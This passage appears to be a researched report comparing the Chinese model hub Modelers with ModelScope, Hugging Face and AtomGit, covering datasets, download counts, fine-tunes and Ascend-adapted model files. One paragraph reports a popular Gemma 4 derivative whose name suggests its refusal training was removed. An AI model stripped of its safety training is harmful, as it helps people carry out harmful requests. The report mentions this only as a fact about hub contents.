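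The short wait also depends heavily on caching, which lets the system reuse earlier work for text it has already processed. The Ascend figures come from a two-hour period, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026) reports that requests averaged 98,440 input tokens and that 97.2% of the input was already in the cache, so the system processed only about 2,760 new tokens per request on average. Users would wait much longer on a service that receives mostly new documents.

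Some commentators expect the release to make adaptation easier for everyone. Chu (2026), in *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code for Huawei's Ascend*, quotes Liu Dingding as saying that developers working with Ascend used to spend a great deal of time on adaptation for slow returns. The 千龙网 commentary *DeepSeek“开源”昇腾 生态杠杆弥补性能差距* (2026) argues that later teams will no longer have to start from zero.

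This is plausible for the basic components. Any large mixture-of-experts model needs fast matrix multiplication and communication between chips, and DeepInfer's Apache 2.0 licence allows commercial reuse. But DeepSeek and Huawei optimised the code for systems of 128 Ascend 950 cards. Someone who wants to run R1 on two A2 servers probably still needs the W8A8 weights and MindIE or vLLM. Teams adapting Qwen or GLM can borrow parts of DeepSeek's code, but they must write and test the parts specific to their own models.

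## Datasets, downloads and size compared with ModelScope and Hugging Face

Modelers hosts datasets as well as models, but the only dataset with a confirmed name is a small teaching file. The operators planned to host many more. In September 2024, 天翼云 wrote that Modelers was working with the dataset platform OpenDataLab and "will support" more than 7,000 datasets. No later statement confirms that these were added.

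### OpenDataLab and the planned datasets

OpenDataLab belongs to the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which also develops the InternLM models. *OpenDataLab* (He, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that the platform has more than 6,500 datasets, collected from academic papers, other public platforms and individual users. The Modelers plan covered about that many datasets, so the operators probably meant to offer nearly all of OpenDataLab's.

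The collection includes over 6 billion images, 800 million video clips, 1 trillion tokens of text and 20,000 hours of audio, in about 80 terabytes. That is less than 12 kilobytes per image or clip, even without counting the text and audio, and far too little for a video. OpenDataLab therefore probably doesn't store every item itself, and some of the datasets contain only links and descriptions of images and videos on other websites. A copy of such a dataset on Modelers would still depend on those websites.

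OpenDataLab also tries to make datasets easier to combine. For example, PASCAL VOC2007 and COCO2017 both contain photographs with labelled objects, but they store the labels in different formats, so a program cannot merge them directly. OpenDataLab's Data Set Description Language (DSDL) describes both in one format. A few lines of code can then join them for training. He and colleagues had prepared just over 100 datasets this way, a small share of the total.

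It is unclear what "support" meant in the 2024 plan. Modelers could copy the files to its own servers, list the datasets with links to OpenDataLab, or let its download software fetch them from there. Storage should not be an obstacle, since 80 terabytes is little for a cloud company. Licences need more care because some that OpenDataLab handles forbid commercial use or modified versions, and the same terms would apply to copies on Modelers.

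OpenDataLab's data would not be exclusive to Modelers either. OpenDataLab has a page on Hugging Face, where it presents WanJuan 3.0, a multilingual text collection. The first part, from January 2025, has 300 billion tokens in Thai, Russian, Arabic, Korean and Vietnamese.

### The identity dataset

The only confirmed dataset on Modelers is `AI-Research/identity`, which is used to train a model to give a new answer when asked who it is. A user's notes on fine-tuning with openMind show how it works.

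The user registers on Modelers, joins a group there and applies for an Ascend processor, then downloads the dataset and Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters. The dataset contains sample conversations with placeholders for the model's name and its maker. The user replaces them with 张三 (Zhang San, a Chinese equivalent of John Doe) and OpenMind, then trains all the model's parameters for 500 steps. On one processor, each step uses four conversations, so the model processes 2,000 examples in all, including repeats. After training, the model gives its name as Zhang San.

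Such a short exercise can change a model's answer about its own identity, so that answer is poor evidence of its origin. The repository's history and the original developer's model card are better evidence.

According to the notes, the Qwen model comes from `openMind-ecosystem/Qwen2.5-0.5B`, so the openMind-ecosystem account hosts at least one model.

### Total numbers of models, datasets and users

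There is no confirmed total for the models, datasets, users or downloads on Modelers for any date. The few dozen repositories named in guides and announcements do not show how large the site is.

ModelScope publishes totals more often. *魔搭社区2周年* (Li, 2025) reports the figures that ModelScope's founder, Zhou Jingren, announced at a developer conference in June 2025. *From open-source debate to on-the-ground practice* (Hangzhou government, 2026) gives a total twice as high just over six months later. The latest figures come from ModelScope's own report, *Global Value and Practical Exploration of the AI Open Source Ecosystem* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which also counts the platform's datasets.

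Hugging Face (2026) published rounded totals for its hub in March, and its model page showed an exact count in June.

| Hub | Date | Models | Datasets | Users | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modelers | | | | | |
| ModelScope | 30 June 2025 | Over 70,000 | | 16 million | Li |
| ModelScope | January 2026 | Over 140,000 | | Over 20 million | Hangzhou government |
| ModelScope | April 2026 | Over 170,000 | Nearly 30,000 | Over 25 million | Dai and colleagues |
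| Hugging Face | 17 March 2026 | Over 2 million | Over 500,000 | 13 million | Hugging Face |
| Hugging Face | 16 June 2026 | 2,977,069 | | | Hugging Face |

In spring 2026, Hugging Face had at least eleven times as many models as ModelScope and about seventeen times as many datasets. With all 7,000 planned datasets, Modelers would have had about a quarter as many datasets as ModelScope and under 2% as many as Hugging Face.

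In contrast, the user figures are almost twice as high for ModelScope as for Hugging Face. The hubs may count users differently; for example, one may include people who visit without an account. Figures announced at promotional events also deserve some caution. Li's article describes ModelScope's growth from just over 100 models to 70,000 as 200-fold, although it would be closer to 700-fold.

### How fast ModelScope grows

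ModelScope gained 100,000 models between 30 June 2025 and 22 March 2026, according to GMT8 Press' *The Magic Community has seen a user growth of nearly ten million* (2026). That is over 11,000 a month.

The site's periodic lists of new items give more detail. Most copies are undated, but the models in them show roughly when each list was published.

| List | New models | New datasets |
|---|---|---|
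| ModelScope, late December 2024 | 1,039 | 128 |
| ModelScope, mid-January 2025 | 3,239 | 711 |
| ModelScope, about the end of January 2025 | 6,205 | 823 |
| ModelScope, early June 2025 | 1,910 | 183 |
| ModelScope, early July 2025 | 2,662 | 263 |

Not all the lists state how many days they cover. ModelScope's *魔搭社区模型速递(7.20-7.26)* covers one week and includes 216 new datasets, close to the numbers for June and early July. If the June and early July lists were also weekly, ModelScope was adding between 8,000 and 11,500 models a month, which fits the growth in its totals.

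The list with 6,205 models is harder to interpret. It includes Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL and the small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which both came out around Chinese New Year. The number may be high because uploads surged after those releases, because the list covers more than a week, or both.

No similar lists are available for Modelers, so its rate of growth is unknown.

### What a download count measures

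A download count measures requests for files, not how many people use a model or how much they use it. A company might download a model once and copy it to a thousand machines, which counts as one download. An automated software test that starts with an empty disk might download the same model every time it runs, adding thousands of downloads without adding any users.

Each hub also decides which files count, how to treat repeat requests and what period to show. The download figures on Hugging Face's model list normally cover the previous 30 days, not the full period since a model's release.

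That list shows how far downloads can differ from other signs of interest. In June 2026, Hugging Face showed 18.9 million downloads for Qwen3-0.6B and 4.65 million for DeepSeek-R1, but R1 had about 13,400 likes, ten times as many as the Qwen model. Qwen3-0.6B has under a billion parameters and runs on almost any computer, which makes it convenient for automated tests, while R1 needs one or more large servers.

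Downloads of a single model can also be spread over several repositories. On Hugging Face, a compressed version of Qwen3.5-9B from unsloth, a developer of fine-tuning software, had 706,000 downloads in June, which a count of Alibaba's original repository alone would leave out. On Modelers, someone who downloads only one of the Ascend guides to the same model may add to a site-wide total without receiving the model itself.

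Even counts from one hub can be hard to compare. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study of Hugging Face's weekly download records from June 2020 to August 2025, covers 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. For 2026, Hugging Face reported about 2.045 billion downloads of Qwen models alone, according to CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026). Downloads grew quickly, but different rules about which models and requests to count may explain part of the difference.

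CCPIT also reports more than 3 billion downloads of Qwen models across all platforms. This total is cumulative, while the smaller figure is for 2026, so the difference between them is not the number of downloads from ModelScope and other hubs.

Comparing one model's downloads across all three hubs would avoid some of these problems, but the figures are missing. In August 2026, Hugging Face showed 5.31 million downloads for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, 2.52 million for GLM-5.2 and 1.41 million for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Modelers has announced that it also hosts the Qwen model, but there is no confirmed download figure for it on Modelers or ModelScope.

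GitCode's AI site has a copy of the earlier Qwen3.5-35B-A3B under the account name Qwen. The model's page shows zero downloads, but the counter may not have loaded.

### Fine-tunes and foreign models

The number of models on a hub is a poor guide to its usefulness. Hugging Face reports that its 200 most popular models account for 49.6% of downloads, while about half of all its models have fewer than 200 downloads each. A much smaller hub could therefore meet a large share of demand if it had the models people want most. The known part of Modelers' catalogue resembles such a selection, since it consists mainly of prominent Chinese releases.

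Modelers appears to have far fewer model versions made by ordinary users. Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, reports that Alibaba has released more than 460 Qwen models and that other developers have made over 300,000 derivatives. These derivatives outnumber all the models ModelScope had in April, so many must be elsewhere, probably on Hugging Face.

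Some of these derivatives are widely downloaded. On Hugging Face, a version of Qwen3.5-9B by a user called Jackrong had 306,000 downloads in June. Its name suggests it was trained on outputs from DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Another user's version of Google's Gemma 4 had 236,000. Its name includes "OBLITERATED", which suggests that its maker removed the training that leads the model to refuse harmful requests.

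Users can upload fine-tuned models to Modelers too, but most of the confirmed repositories come from accounts that copy original weights or adapt them to Ascend. The site may therefore have fewer models with their safety training removed, though no count exists to test this.

ModelScope also has more foreign models that their developers clearly back. In June 2025, its more than 500 contributing organisations included Google and Nvidia, and Zhou told Li that model creators upload their work themselves. ModelScope's lists include Microsoft's phi-4 and Google's Gemma 3n, and GMT8 Press reports that the French company Mistral also has models there.

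Modelers has some foreign models too, such as T5 and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, but there is no evidence that their developers uploaded them.

Modelers and ModelScope are harder to tell apart by how they describe themselves. Modelers calls itself a neutral, public-interest community run by a council, and ModelScope calls itself neutral and non-profit. Both have large technology companies among their founders.

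### Ascend versions on other hubs

Files made for Ascend are the most likely reason to choose Modelers over a larger hub, but other hubs, especially AtomGit, offer some of the same material.

AtomGit took its current form on 28 October 2025, when GitCode and the OpenAtom Foundation, a Chinese open-source organisation, combined their platforms, according to GitCode's *About Us*. CSDN and Huawei's cloud business had launched GitCode two years earlier. Pandaily's *New AI Community Launches with Full Support for Domestic GPUs and NPUs* (2025) reports that the new platform hosts models and datasets and gives users access to Chinese-made GPUs and NPUs. Alibaba's cloud company, a backer of ModelScope, helped develop AtomGit.

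AtomGit may also be large. China Electronics News (2026) quotes a Chinese industry ministry official as saying that a "national-level" open-source AI community has over 11 million users and 70,000 models. The article doesn't name the community or link the figures to Modelers. The community is plausibly AtomGit, but this is unconfirmed.

| Hub | Confirmed material for Ascend |
|---|---|
| Modelers | W8A8 versions of DeepSeek-V3, R1 and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B; a 4-bit GLM-5; guides for vLLM, SGLang and MindIE |
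| AtomGit | Guides to Qwen3.6-27B from the vLLM and SGLang teams for Ascend |
| ModelScope | A version of GLM-5.1 for Ascend 950DT chips |
| Hugging Face | |

ModelScope probably has more than the table shows. Modelers' launch command for Qwen3.5-9B contains a ModelScope folder path that includes the name `vllm-ascend`. ModelScope's download software names folders after the account and repository, so the vLLM team for Ascend probably had a copy of the model on ModelScope. The path does not show whether the team had changed the weights.

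The blank for Hugging Face is weaker evidence of a gap. According to its Hugging Face page, an account named 昇腾 (Ascend) had 19 members but no public models in October 2025. But this is only one account on a site with millions of models, and others could have uploaded Ascend-adapted versions.

Huawei's model finder for Ascend sends users to AtomGit's site for more models. Huawei-linked teams also publish guides on both Modelers and AtomGit, so someone who needs instructions for a recent Qwen model has little reason to prefer Modelers.

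The case for Modelers is stronger for some compressed files, such as the GLM-5.1 ones and the W8A8 version of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B that 天翼云 and 魔乐社区 both recommend. It is unconfirmed whether any other hub has the same files. But the GLM-5.1 version for 950DT chips is on ModelScope, so even Ascend users may need more than one hub.
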